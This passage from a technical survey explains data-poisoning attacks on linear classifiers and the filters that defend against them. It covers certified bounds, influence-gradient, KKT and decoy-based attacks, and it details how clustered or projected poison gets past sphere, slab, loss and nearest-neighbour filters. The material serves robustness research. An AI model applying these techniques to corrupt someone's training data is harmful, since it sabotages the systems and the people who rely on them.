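Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender an oracle filter that combines the sphere and slab rules. For an SVM, the highest-loss point is the one with the lowest margin. The algorithm can find it by solving a small convex problem for each label and taking the point with the higher loss.

With ε up to 30%, no attack that the researchers tried raised the test error above 4% on either image dataset, MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish. The certified bounds at 30% were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. They bound the hinge loss, and therefore the 0-1 error too, for every attack in the class, provided that the two approximations hold.

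The candidate attack reached the upper bound on both datasets, as expected from the regret argument. Except at small ε, the trained model also fitted the poison almost perfectly, so the second step of the derivation added very little slack to the bound. The researchers think that any point that passes this filter is easy to fit without harming the rest of the model, and that the model fits such points once there are enough of them. Two simpler attacks did worse. Copying clean points with the opposite label was too weak, and gradient ascent on the poisoned points seemed to get stuck at local maxima. The candidate attack's algorithm could spread its points out, but it placed most of them near a single location on the edge of the feasible set.

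Text is harder to handle because word counts must be whole numbers. The researchers ignored this requirement when computing the upper bound, which is safe because doing so enlarges the feasible set. The attack needed valid e-mails and reviews, so on Enron they used a solver that finds approximately optimal whole-number points. IMDB was too large for this solver, so they solved the problem with fractional counts and rounded them at random. Both shortcuts widen the gap between the bound and the attack. The gap was large on both datasets, so the certificates for them give little reassurance.

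The IMDB attack is a more important result than the certified bound. Adding 750 poisoned reviews, equal to 3% of the clean training data, raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Even a defender who knew the exact centroids would have accepted these reviews, so the weakness comes from the shape of the feasible set.

### When the poison moves the filter

When the defender estimates the centroids from poisoned data, the feasible set depends on D_p, so the attacker must choose all the points together. Reversing the order of play still gives an upper bound, but the argument that the bound is close to M no longer works.

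That argument relied on the attacker being able to mix acceptable attacks. Any mixture of two acceptable attacks is acceptable under a fixed filter, but may not be when the filter depends on the data. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a filter with a radius of 2 accepts 30% poison at 2.6, because the poison has pulled the class mean from 0 to 0.6. By symmetry, it also accepts 30% poison at −2.6. But if the attacker puts half of the poison at each location, the mean stays at 0 and the filter rejects all of it. The set of acceptable attacks is therefore not convex, so duality, the near-equality of the two orders of play, can fail.

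Steinhardt and colleagues still ran the same algorithm, but each round had to find the worst acceptable distribution of poison for the current θ, instead of the worst point. For an SVM with sphere and slab filters, they showed that this distribution needs at most four locations, two in each class. One holds points with a margin below 1, which contribute to the loss, and the other holds points with a margin of at least 1, which do not.

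To prove this, suppose an attack places points of the same class at two locations, both with a margin below 1. Merging them at their weighted average doesn't move the class centroid, so the feasible set doesn't change. With the centroids fixed, the set is convex, so it also contains the average. The hinge loss is linear for margins below 1, so the total loss doesn't change either. The same argument applies to points with zero loss. These are useful to an attacker because they can shift a centroid so that harmful points fall inside the feasible set.

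With four locations, the problem depends only on the inner products among seven vectors: the four locations, the two clean centroids and θ. The attacker can therefore search over a 7 × 7 table of inner products instead of thousands of coordinates. The table must be one that real vectors could produce, which makes the search a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. The researchers then recover the four locations from the table. The program takes the share of poison at each location as an input, so they try many random shares and keep the one with the highest loss. This weakens the certificate slightly, because an upper bound requires the true maximum, which a random search can miss.

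The resulting attacks rotate the slab. In the earlier invented data with 784 features, the centroids are 5 units apart and honest points lie about 28 units from their own centroid. If the classes are equal in size and the attacker labels a 30% attack entirely as +1, that class has six poisoned points for every ten clean ones. The attacker puts all the poisoned points at one location. Measured from the +1 centroid, it is 10 units in the direction of the −1 centroid, and therefore 5 units beyond the −1 centroid, and 5.8 units to the side. Under an oracle filter, the poisoned points have a slab score of 50, far above the cut-off of about 10.

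But the poison has moved the +1 centroid by 3.75 units towards the other class and 2.2 units sideways. This turns the line between the centroids by 60 degrees. The poison now lies at right angles to that line, so its slab score is about zero. It is only 7 units from its new centroid, so the sphere filter accepts it too. With 3% poison, the attacker would have to place it about 28 units sideways for the same effect. That is at the edge of the sphere, and a classifier can fit such a distant point with a small weight on the sideways direction, which hardly affects its predictions on clean data.

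The attack that Steinhardt and colleagues found on MNIST-1-7 has the same geometry. At ε = 30%, it puts nearly all its points at one location far beyond the opposite centroid. This raised the test error from 1% to 40% and the hinge loss from 0.03 to 0.69. On Dogfish, the test error rose from 1% to 22%. An oracle filter had kept the test error below 4% on both datasets with the same amount of poison, so almost all of this damage comes from the attacker's influence on the filter.

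Small attacks do not have this influence. At ε of 5% or less, the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, and the researchers consider the dataset safe, although that loss would still allow an error of up to 12%. They conclude that data-dependent filters seem more vulnerable as well as harder to analyse. This holds for large attacks, but few attackers can add poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, and Koh and colleagues later called such budgets less realistic.

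### Why some datasets resist and others do not

The same filter protects MNIST-1-7 but fails on IMDB. Steinhardt and colleagues explain the difference by the position of the centroids and the number of irrelevant features. The centroids of the digits 1 and 7 are far apart relative to the spread of each class, so a point that passes the slab filter can't be far on the wrong side. Most of IMDB's many features say little about whether a review is positive. Each of these features gives the attacker another direction to move in but doesn't increase the distance between the centroids. This explanation is a plausible interpretation of results on four datasets, but it wasn't tested, and Koh and colleagues still listed the question as open.

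Suya and colleagues studied it with both theory and experiments. They first solved a one-feature case exactly. The two classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the attacker may use any feature value between −u and u, and the classifier chooses a threshold and which side of it to call positive. Under mild conditions, the best attack uses only the two extreme points, −u labelled +1 and u labelled −1. If the poison is strong enough, the classifier swaps which side it calls positive. With class means 4σ apart, the error then rises from 2.3% to 97.7%. Otherwise the poison only shifts the threshold, and a wide gap between the classes limits how many points the shift affects. Wide separation, low spread and a small u all make the task harder to poison.

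For data with many features, they project everything onto the clean model's weight vector and measure three quantities: the distance between the projected class means (separation), the standard deviation within the classes (spread), and the length of the range that permitted points can cover (size). They also prove that the error after the best attack can't exceed the clean model's loss plus ε times the loss of a point that is wrong by the full size. This is a version of the 2017 bound in which θ is the clean model. It is looser but shows directly why the size of the feasible set matters.

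They then ran four leading attacks on linear SVMs without any filter, so that only the limits on feature values constrained the poison. In the table below, Adult is a dataset of census records, and the last column shows how many percentage points the best attack added to the error at ε = 3%.

| Dataset | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
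| Adult | 9.65 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.44 | 0.14 | 6.6 |
| Dogfish | 5.14 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| Enron | 1.18 | 0.01 | 31.9 |

Only datasets with a high ratio of separation to size resist the attacks. IMDB has the lowest ratio, 0.002, which agrees with the 2017 explanation, although the attacks ran too slowly to test on it. A low error before the attack does not protect a dataset. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron e-mails nearest to the decision boundary, the clean error fell from 2.9% to 0.2%, but the attack still raised the error by 33.1 percentage points.

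Adult supports the theory least. Its clean error is 21.5%, and the ratios in the table use only the test points that the clean model classifies correctly. Over all test points, its ratio of separation to spread falls to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although Adult is one of the most resistant datasets. The researchers defend the restriction by arguing that poisoning can only cause new errors on points that the model previously classified correctly. This is reasonable, but it means the first ratio alone doesn't predict the rise in error unless the analyst chooses the right points.

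The table compares different datasets, so something else could explain the pattern. Suya and colleagues therefore also altered MNIST-1-7 itself. They first let poisoned pixels take values from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1. Images with values above 1 could not exist, but the change affects only the size of the feasible set. As c rose from 1 to 10, the damage from a 3% attack grew from 2.4 to 15.6 points. In a second test, they replaced images far from the decision boundary with copies of images near it. The ratio of separation to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the damage rose to 8.1 points. The ratio of separation to size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12. However, doubling the pixel range in the first test gave the same ratio of 0.12 and only 3.6 points of damage, so most of the extra damage in the second test seems to come from the overlap between the classes.

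This also explains what the sphere and slab filters do. Adding both to the defence hardly changed the ratio of separation to spread but sharply reduced the size:

| Dataset | ε | Separation ÷ size, without and with filters | Rise in error, without and with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 0.23 → 0.43 | 7.7 → 1.0 |
| Dogfish | 3% | 0.05 → 0.12 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Enron | 3% | 0.01 → 0.11 | 31.9 → 25.6 |

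With filters, Enron and Dogfish have nearly the same ratio of separation to size, but the damage to Enron is six times as large. A filter can shrink the region open to the attacker, but it can't separate two classes that overlap. The certificates also indicate that filtering helps. Without filters, Suya and colleagues computed the 2017 bound at 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish with only 3% poison. With the oracle filter, the bounds were 7% and 10% with 30% poison.

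If overlap is the problem, better features should help, and some evidence suggests that they do. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Better networks raised the ratios of separation to spread and separation to size, and reduced the damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error. When the networks had not been trained on trucks or ships, the correlations were weaker, at −0.66 for separation to spread and −0.90 for separation to size. The experiment assumes that nobody has poisoned the network that supplies the features.

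### What the method needs

The 2017 algorithm takes the clean training data as an input, so a defender who suspects that the data already contain poison can't use it to certify the model trained on them. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for the design stage. Someone building an image classifier could run it on several known image datasets and choose a filter that does well on all of them. Results vary so much between datasets that this gives useful evidence only if the classifier's training data resemble the datasets tested.

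The loss must also be convex. A neural network's training can end in many local minima, and an attacker might steer it towards a bad one. The algorithm might still produce useful attacks on such models, but its upper bounds would not be valid.

Finally, each round depends on an efficient search for the worst accepted point. For SVMs and logistic regression, this means minimising a linear function over the feasible set, which is easy for the sphere and slab filters and possible for some discrete sets. If the search misses the worst point, the recorded value of U(θ) is too low and cannot certify a bound on the damage. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the framework can handle the loss filter, whose feasible set changes with the trained model.

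## The influence attack: moving poisoned points by gradient and refitting the filter

The 2017 method made the attacker's problem solvable by replacing the test loss with the training loss. The influence attack, which Koh and colleagues developed a year later, keeps the test loss but is not guaranteed to find the best attack. The attacker starts with ordinary points that have the wrong labels, estimates which direction of movement for each point would raise the test loss fastest, moves the points slightly in those directions, and repeats. The attack is named after influence functions, which come from robust statistics and estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point changed.

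### From flipped labels to optimised poison

The basic version of the attack has six steps:

1. Draw εn clean training points at random from those that the filter would still accept with the opposite label, and flip their labels.
2. Fit the filter to the clean and poisoned data together.
3. Discard the points that fail, and train the model on the rest.
4. For each poisoned point, estimate the gradient of the test loss with respect to the point's features, and move the point a short way along it.
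5. Replace any poisoned point that has left the feasible set with the nearest point inside it.
6. Return to step 2.

The labels stay fixed after step 1 because a label has only two values and a gradient requires a continuous variable. This version refits the filter after every gradient step, whereas the alternating procedure described earlier finishes its search before refitting. Step 3 also removes clean points, as the real defender would. The assumption that the filter keeps all the clean data therefore affects only the gradient in step 4, which ignores that moving the poisoned points may change which clean points the filter keeps.

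### How the model responds when a point moves

A poisoned point affects the test loss only through the trained weights, so the attacker has to work out how the weights respond to a small movement. Training ends at the weights θ̂ where the regularisation term and the pulls of all N training points cancel out:

λθ̂ + (1/N) Σ ∇ℓ(θ̂; xᵢ, yᵢ) = 0.

If a poisoned point x̃ with label ỹ moves slightly, its pull changes and the terms no longer cancel. The weights must shift until they do. Working out that shift and multiplying it by the slope of the test loss gives the influence gradient:

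∂L/∂x̃ = −(1/N) gᵀ H⁻¹ [∂²ℓ(θ̂; x̃, ỹ)/∂θ∂x̃].

The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

- The mixed derivative in square brackets measures how the point's pull on each weight changes when each of its features changes.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the regularised training loss. Its inverse converts a change in pull into a shift in the weights.
- g is the average gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights. It converts the shift in the weights into a change in test loss.

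*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which derives this formula, describes H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the other points hold the weights firmly in place, a change in pull achieves little. Where they hardly vary, only regularisation resists. On Enron, λ is 0.09. If the training data add curvature of 0.91 in one direction and none in another, H is 1 in the first and 0.09 in the second, so the same change in pull moves the weights 11 times as far in the second. The gradient therefore favours features on which the clean data have little to say. (Koh and colleagues leave out the factor 1/N, which only rescales the step.)

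The formula is much simpler for the hinge loss. When a poisoned point's margin is below 1, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is −ỹx̃. The mixed derivative is therefore −ỹ times the identity matrix, and the gradient used to move the point is (ỹ/N)H⁻¹g. This gradient doesn't depend on the point's location, so all poisoned points that share a label and have margins well below 1 should move in the same direction.

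The vector g adds up the legitimate e-mails and subtracts the spam, counting only test e-mails that the model gets wrong or only just gets right. Apart from the adjustment for resistance, poison labelled as spam therefore moves towards legitimate mail, and poison labelled as legitimate moves towards spam. Near the corner of the hinge, the attacker uses the smoothed loss.

The attacker can compute s = H⁻¹g without writing out the Hessian H, which for Enron would have 26 million entries. The vector s minimises ½sᵀHs − gᵀs, and the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve such problems, can find it using only products of H with one vector at a time. Each product takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. The attacker solves for s once per round and reuses it for every poisoned point.

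The formula is exact only when the loss is smooth and the poisoned point moves infinitesimally. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* tests a related estimate, the effect of deleting a training point. Using a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated effect on one misclassified test image, removing one at a time. The estimates closely matched the real changes in loss. In the poisoning attack, retraining in every round also stops errors from building up in the weights.

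### Projecting back onto the feasible set

After each gradient step, some points will have left the feasible set. Step 5 moves each of them to the nearest accepted point in straight-line distance. For each class, the sphere filter, the slab filter and the two combined all accept a convex region, so there is always exactly one nearest point, and standard software can find it.

Suppose the sphere filter accepts points within 10 units of a centroid at (0, 0), and a poisoned point starts on the edge at (10, 0). A gradient step moves it to (10, 3), which is about 10.4 units from the centroid. Projection then moves it back to the edge, at about (9.6, 2.9). This removes the extra distance from the centroid but keeps most of the sideways movement, so over many rounds the point slides along the edge towards a more damaging position.

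Attackers still combine moving points by gradient with refitting the filter. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* applies this method to models that predict a number instead of a class. Because the labels are continuous, the attacker can move them by gradient too. The attacker computes the gradient by differentiating backwards through the steps of a training run, which avoids the inverse Hessian.

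### Why clustered points pass three of the filters

The basic attack moves each of its εn points separately. Because the points start in different places, they often end up far apart, which makes them easier to detect. Koh and colleagues therefore use a concentrated attack, which optimises one location for each class and puts all the poison of that class there. To match the average result of random label flipping, they divide the poison between the classes in inverse proportion to class size. On Enron, where about 30% of the e-mails are spam, this means about 87 poisoned e-mails labelled as spam and 37 labelled as legitimate.

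Clustering the poisoned points defeats the nearest-neighbour filter. With 87 copies of one poisoned point, each copy's fifth-nearest neighbour is another copy at distance zero, however far the cluster is from any unpoisoned e-mail.

The singular-value filter discards points according to their residual, the part that the chosen directions don't capture. If 87 copies of a point each have a residual of length r, together they add 87r² to the total squared error. A single extra direction would remove all of that error, so the decomposition is likely to include it. If 87 separate points had residuals of the same length in unrelated directions, the total would be the same, but each extra direction would remove only r². The decomposition would then probably leave those directions out, and the filter would discard many of the points.

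If the loss filter's preliminary model fits one of the 87 copies, it fits them all, so fitting them lowers the total training loss much more than fitting one isolated point would. This effect is less certain than the other two. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that evading the loss filter this way depends partly on luck, since nothing in the attack ensures that the poisoned points will have low loss.

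Concentration does nothing against the sphere and slab filters, which the attacker deals with through projection.

### Two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, restricting the poison to two locations does not weaken the attack. Suppose the defender trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression on the points inside a fixed feasible set, and the set is convex for each class. If an attack with ñ poisoned points makes the defender learn particular weights, then another attack can produce exactly the same weights with at most ñ points at only two locations, one per class. The second attack may need a fractional number of copies of a point.

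The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the learned weights. Regularisation makes the loss strictly convex, so only one set of weights meets this condition, and the poisoned points affect it only through the sum of their gradients. If one attack produces a model with weights θ̂, any other attack with the same total gradient at θ̂ therefore produces the same model.

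For an SVM, a poisoned point with a margin below 1 has a pull of ỹx̃. As in the 2017 argument for four locations, the attacker can merge all such points in a class at their average without changing the total pull. The attacker can also drop points with margins above 1, which have no pull, so the new attack may be smaller. A point with a margin of exactly 1, at the corner of the hinge, may exert only part of the full pull, which is one source of fractional copies.

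In logistic regression, a point with margin m has a pull of strength 1/(1 + eᵐ), which lies between 0 and 1. The replacement is then an average of the points weighted by these strengths. For example, two points of the same class with margins of 2 and −2 have strengths of 0.12 and 0.88. Their weighted average has a margin of −1.52 and a strength of 0.82. The original strengths add up to 1, so 1.22 copies of the average have the same total pull as the two points. Koh and colleagues show that the number of copies needed never exceeds the original number of points. Their general proof covers any loss of this type whose pull grows in a suitably regular way, and they extend the result to SVMs with K classes, where K(K − 1) locations are enough.

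The theorem makes the search much smaller. On Enron, the attacker chooses about 10,000 values instead of 634,000, and computes two gradients and two projections per round instead of 124 of each. But the theorem guarantees only that a two-location version of each attack exists, so a gradient search over two locations can still stop at a poor local maximum.

Several of the theorem's conditions hold only approximately in practice. Costa and colleagues, who also study logistic regression, note that the theorem allows fractional copies and a smaller total, so it does not justify using two locations when the attacker must add an exact number of points to each class. In the example above, 0.78 of a copy is left over, and in logistic regression no location has zero pull. They keep a separate location for every poisoned point. The proof also assumes that the strength of regularisation does not depend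 on the number of training points, but it changes slightly with that number if the defender averages the loss. At ε = 3%, neither problem is likely to matter much.

Whole-number features cause a more basic difficulty, because the average of two valid e-mails usually contains fractional word counts. On text data, the theorem applies only if the attacker may use fractional counts.

Refitting the filter violates the condition that the feasible set is fixed. If the attacker merges many points into two, the filter parameters may change, and the two new points may no longer pass the filter. Koh and colleagues expect the change to usually help the attacker, since clustered points look more normal. For an SVM with sphere and slab filters, the attacker risks dropping points that do not affect the model directly but may have kept a centroid where the attacker needed it. This is why Steinhardt and colleagues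 needed up to four locations when the poison could move the filter.

### Can the defender just remove duplicates?

A defender who deletes repeated points would reduce 124 poisoned e-mails to two. Koh and colleagues reply that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy, which makes the copies distinct but leaves them clustered.

The attacker can add plenty of such noise without the nearest-neighbour filter removing the copies. If the attacker adds independent noise of standard deviation s to each of Dogfish's 2,048 features, two copies end up about 64s apart. The filter allows distances as large as those between most honest points, so the attacker only needs to keep 64s below that level. A stronger form of the objection is that a defender could look for suspiciously crowded regions. None of the five filters does this, and the nearest-neighbour filter is more likely to keep points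 in crowded regions. However, honest data can be crowded too. Spammers send near-identical messages in bulk, so a filter that removed dense groups would also remove genuine examples of spam.

### Rounding word counts

On text data, the attacker lets word counts be fractional during the search and rounds them at random afterwards. A count of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, so its expected value is still 2.3. But rounding also pushes points away from their centroid. If 5,000 words each have a count of 0.01, they add 0.5 to the point's squared length before rounding. Afterwards, about 50 of them have a count of 1, and together they add 50. Steinhardt and colleagues compensated with a more cautious threshold, which gave up part of the feasible set. Koh and colleagues instead limited the expected squared distance after rounding. For a count x between the whole numbers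 k and k + 1, the expected square of the rounded count is (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1), which is a straight line from k² to (k + 1)². The distance limit can therefore be written with linear constraints, as in a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The resulting counts also tend to be nearly whole, so rounding alters them less. The constraint controls only the average distance, so an individual e-mail may still fail the filter. To keep the poison clustered, the attacker submits each rounded e-mail two or three times.

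### Results on three datasets

Koh and colleagues tested the attack with ε between 0.5% and 3%, and took the lowest test error across the five filters as the attacker's result. They left out IMDB because the attack was too slow to run on it.

Enron was very vulnerable. With 1% poison, the test error rose from 3% to 13%, so 41 poisoned e-mails caused about 100 extra mistakes on 1,035 test e-mails. With 3% poison, Koh and colleagues give the error as both 21% and 23% for the same experiment, and they later repeated the higher figure. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 5% with 1% poison and to 8% with 3%. The attack had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. The 2017 certificates give the same order of vulnerability.

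The five filters did not contribute equally to limiting the damage:

- **Sphere.** This filter is essential. Without a limit on distance, the attacker can change the model arbitrarily.
- **Slab.** It lowers the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, which matters most where the error is already low. Without it, 1% poison raised the error to 4% on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish.
- **Loss.** It lowers the error on Enron by a few points, mainly because of rounding. If a word has a large weight in the model, rounding its count from 0.01 up to 1 can give a harmless-looking e-mail a high loss.
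- **Nearest-neighbour and singular-value.** These add almost nothing. The attack would do just as much damage if the defender dropped both.

The last result is specific to an attack designed to cluster its points. Against the basic version, which spreads them out, the singular-value and loss filters remove many of the poisoned e-mails, and the error on Enron never rises above about 10%. A defender who tested the filters only against the basic attack would have concluded that they worked fairly well. Clustering explains only part of the difference between the two versions. Omitting the linear constraints alone lowers the error the attacker can cause by a few percentage points, and in the 2018 account the basic version also lacks the smoothed hinge loss.

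### What refitting adds

Koh and colleagues measured the value of refitting by comparing the full attack with one that fits the filter only once, on clean data. In both cases, the defender fitted the real filter to the clean and poisoned data together. On Enron with 3% poison, the attack still reached 18.3% error without refitting, and refitting raised this by a few percentage points. Rounding makes the results vary from run to run, but the attack with refitting was consistently slightly better.

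The gain from refitting should be small. Refitting mainly helps the attacker turn the line between the two centroids, and therefore the slab, while the sphere is harder to disturb. The attacker can't gain more from turning the slab than the slab filter was preventing, which on Enron is only a few percentage points.

The results differ with large amounts of poison. On MNIST-1-7 with ε = 30%, the attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points without refitting and by 7.5 points with it, so most of the damage came from moving the filter. This is still far below the 39-point rise that Steinhardt and colleagues achieved with semidefinite programming on the same dataset and with the same amount of poison. Their thresholds were also stricter, so looser filters can't explain their larger effect.

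Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the step size or starting points badly, or that gradient steps with refitting may not suit large attacks. Two features of the method make the second explanation worth taking seriously.

The influence gradient has no term for the filter. It measures how moving a poisoned point changes the test loss through the trained weights, with the feasible set held fixed. In the earlier example of a rotated slab, the attacker moved the poison sideways to turn the slab. A gradient attacker would move it sideways only if doing so raised the test loss immediately. Refitting the filter lets this attacker use any room that the last step happened to create, but the attacker still can't plan a step to create it.

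The fixed division of labels may also matter. The digits 1 and 7 are about equally common in MNIST-1-7, so the influence attack splits its poison almost evenly between the classes, and each class receives about three poisoned points for every ten clean ones. The semidefinite attack put nearly all its points at one location, so a single class received about six poisoned points for every ten clean ones. Moving the poison by the same amount therefore shifts that class's centroid more than one and a half times as far as it would under the influence attack.

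## The KKT and min-max attacks: choosing the bad model first

In the influence attack, the attacker moves the poisoned points without knowing what model they will eventually produce, and must retrain after every step to find out. Koh and colleagues designed two other attacks that start by choosing the model. The attacker picks decoy parameters, a weight vector θ_decoy with high test error and low training loss, and then looks for poisoned points that make the defender learn them. This removes the inner optimisation from the bilevel problem, because the attacker can use a short equation to check whether a set of poisoned points leads to θ_decoy.

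### Finding a decoy

A useful decoy model has to do badly on the test set while fitting the clean training data almost as well as the best model does, because the defender picks whichever model has the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned data together. For example, reversing the sign of every weight in a good spam filter raises its error from 3% to about 97%, but no small attack could make the defender learn that model, because it also gets nearly all the clean training points wrong. The Enron dataset has more features than training e-mails, so there is reason to expect many useful decoys.

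The recipe has four steps:

1. Train a model θ_c on the clean data alone.
2. Select the test points on which θ_c has a high loss, meaning those it gets wrong or only just gets right.
3. Flip their labels and make r copies of each. Call the result D_flip.
4. Train a model on D_c and D_flip together. This model is θ_decoy.

Training on test points with flipped labels pushes the model towards wrong answers on the test set. The wrong answers are easier to learn if the selected points had a high loss before the flip. A test e-mail with a margin of 0.2 has a loss of 1.2 after the flip, and a small shift of the decision boundary is enough to fit the new label. An e-mail with a margin of 5 would have a loss of 6 and need a larger shift.

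A short inequality shows why the decoy's loss on the clean data stays low. Let L(θ; D) now stand for the average training loss with the regularisation term included. Since θ_decoy minimises this loss on D_c and D_flip together, its total there cannot exceed the total for θ_c:

|D_c| L(θ_decoy; D_c) + |D_flip| L(θ_decoy; D_flip) ≤ |D_c| L(θ_c; D_c) + |D_flip| L(θ_c; D_flip).

The second term on the left is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Dividing by |D_c| gives

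L(θ_decoy; D_c) ≤ L(θ_c; D_c) + (|D_flip| / |D_c|) L(θ_c; D_flip).

The first term on the right is the lowest loss any model can reach on the clean data. With 200 flipped copies, 4,137 clean Enron e-mails and an average loss of 1.2 on the copies, the decoy's clean loss is at most 0.06 above that minimum.

The inequality is not very informative when D_flip is large, and Koh and colleagues tried some large values. On Enron they made between 1 and 33 copies of each selected e-mail. Even if the threshold selects only 5% of the test e-mails, 33 copies of each come to about 1,700, or 41% of the number of clean e-mails. The inequality is therefore better treated as a guide to where good decoys are likely to be than as a guarantee for each one. Koh and colleagues varied the threshold and the number of copies to produce 99 candidates for Enron. They dropped any candidate that had both a lower test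 error and a higher training loss than some other candidate, which left 48. For IMDB, where each attack takes longer, they kept 18.

(Their list of experimental settings describes step 2 the other way round, as selecting test points whose flipped labels have a high loss. That would pick the e-mails that are hardest to mislabel and would undercut the inequality, so it is probably a slip.)

The procedure for choosing the bad model does not account for the filter. A candidate may have high test error and low clean loss but still be impossible to produce, because the poisoning points it requires all lie outside the feasible set.

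### The KKT attack: solving for the poison

The KKT attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the solution of an optimisation problem must satisfy. For regularised training, they reduce to the equation used to derive the influence gradient, in which the gradients of the regularisation term and of the losses on all the training points sum to zero. The attacker fixes the weights at θ_decoy and solves this equation for the poisoned points.

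With n clean points, let

v = λθ_decoy + (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ_decoy; x, y), summed over the clean data.

This is the slope of the clean training loss at the decoy. It doesn't depend on the poison, so the attacker computes it once. Ignoring a slight change in the weight of the regularisation term, the defender learns the decoy exactly when the poisoned points cancel this slope:

v + (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ_decoy; x̃, ỹ) = 0, summed over the poisoned data.

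No other model can satisfy the condition for the same data. Because two locations are enough for a two-class SVM, the attacker needs only one point x̃₊ labelled +1 and one point x̃₋ labelled −1, with εn copies divided between them in shares ε₊ and ε₋. The hinge loss has gradient −ỹx̃ at a point with a margin below 1, and the condition becomes ε₊x̃₊ − ε₋x̃₋ = v. Since the filter may rule out an exact solution, the attacker looks for the closest match:

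- minimise ‖v − ε₊x̃₊ + ε₋x̃₋‖²,
- where ε₊ + ε₋ = ε,
- both points lie in the feasible set,
- and neither point has a margin above 1 under θ_decoy, since the hinge loss is flat there and the point would have no pull.

If the minimum is zero, the attacker can make the defender learn the decoy exactly, provided that the filter discards no clean points.

The attacker trained the decoy on the clean data and D_flip, so the decoy already satisfies a condition of the same form as this equation, with D_flip in place of the poison. Apart from a difference in the regularisation term, the poisoned points must therefore supply the same total pull as the flipped test points, although there are usually fewer of them. If D_flip contains 500 copies and the attacker may add 124 e-mails, each poisoned e-mail needs about four times the average pull of a flipped one. For the hinge loss, this means larger feature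 values in the right directions.

An attacker could skip this step and submit test points with flipped labels. Koh and colleagues found that a version of this attack ran quickly but did much less damage than their own. They conclude that an attacker facing a filter seems to need control over features as well as labels.

The filter limits how much of the slope each poisoned point can cancel. Suppose the slope v has length 0.6 and ε is 3%. To cancel v, the attacker must place at least one poisoned point 20 units or more from the origin, since 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. If the filter accepts only points within 10 units of the origin, the attacker can cancel at most half of v, and the defender will learn a model other than the attacker's target.

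### When the problem is convex

When the shares ε₊ and ε₋ are fixed, the expression inside the norm is linear in the coordinates of the two points. The sphere and slab filters accept a convex region for each class, so the whole problem is convex and a standard solver finds the globally best pair of points. But the shares multiply the coordinates, so the problem as written is no longer convex when the shares are also unknown. Koh and colleagues therefore use a grid search over seven divisions of the poison between the classes, from all labelled +1 to all labelled −1, and solve a convex problem for each. With 48 decoys, that makes 336 small problems on Enron. The attacker keeps the result that does the most damage.

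A two-class SVM doesn't strictly require the grid. If the attacker solves for the products ε₊x̃₊ and ε₋x̃₋ instead of the coordinates, the constraints stay convex when the shares vary, and a single problem covers every division. However, the grid takes little computation because it involves only seven easy problems.

The grid search takes far more computation with more classes. An SVM with k classes may need k(k − 1) poisoned locations, each with its own share, so the number of combinations in the grid grows exponentially with k². With ten classes, there would be 90 shares to choose.

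The attack also depends on the hinge loss. In logistic regression, how strongly a point affects the gradient varies with its margin, so the norm minimisation is not convex even with fixed shares, and the attacker has to use local search. The problem is more basic for neural networks, because their training loss can have zero gradient at many different sets of weights. Training may therefore end elsewhere even if the poison satisfies the equation at the decoy.

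### Passing the loss filter

The loss filter's feasible set is hard to plan for because it depends on a preliminary model trained on data that includes the poison. In the influence attack, the attacker can only cluster the poisoned points and hope that this model fits them.

A decoy gives the attacker an estimate of that preliminary model in advance. If the attack works, the model will be close to θ_decoy, so the attacker can add one more constraint to the feasible set:

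ℓ(θ_decoy; x̃, ỹ) ≤ τ.

For the hinge loss, this only requires the point's margin under the decoy to be at least 1 − τ. This constraint is linear, so the KKT problem remains convex. Koh and colleagues choose τ for the KKT attack based on the distribution of losses under the decoy, and fix it at 0.25 for the min-max attack.

Suppose a poisoned e-mail has a margin of −4 under the clean model and 0.8 under the decoy. A loss filter fitted on clean data would give it a loss of 5 and discard it. If the attack has pulled the preliminary model to the decoy, the loss is only 0.2. Clean e-mails that the decoy misclassifies all have losses above 1. If they make up more than 5% of their class, a filter that removes the 5% of that class with the highest losses removes only these clean e-mails and leaves the poison in place. This helps the attacker further, because the removed e-mails are among the honest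 data that most contradict the decoy.

How well the constraint works depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the poison moves the preliminary model only part of the way to the decoy, the poisoned points have higher losses than the attacker planned for, and the filter may catch some of them. The same can happen when the defender trains in a way the attacker didn't expect.

The decoy provides no similar constraint for the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters. The attacker still relies on clustering to pass those two.

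### The min-max attack: the worst point that the decoy fits

The second attack modifies a 2017 algorithm by Steinhardt and colleagues, which Koh and colleagues call the basic min-max attack. In the basic version, the attacker repeatedly adds whichever point has the highest loss under the current θ among those the defence accepts. Its objective is the combined loss, L(θ̂; D_c) + ε L(θ̂; D_p), although only the clean term is informative about test error.

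An invented comparison of two attacks at ε = 3% shows how this can mislead the attacker:

| | Loss on clean data | Loss on poison | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison that the model never fits | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.35 |
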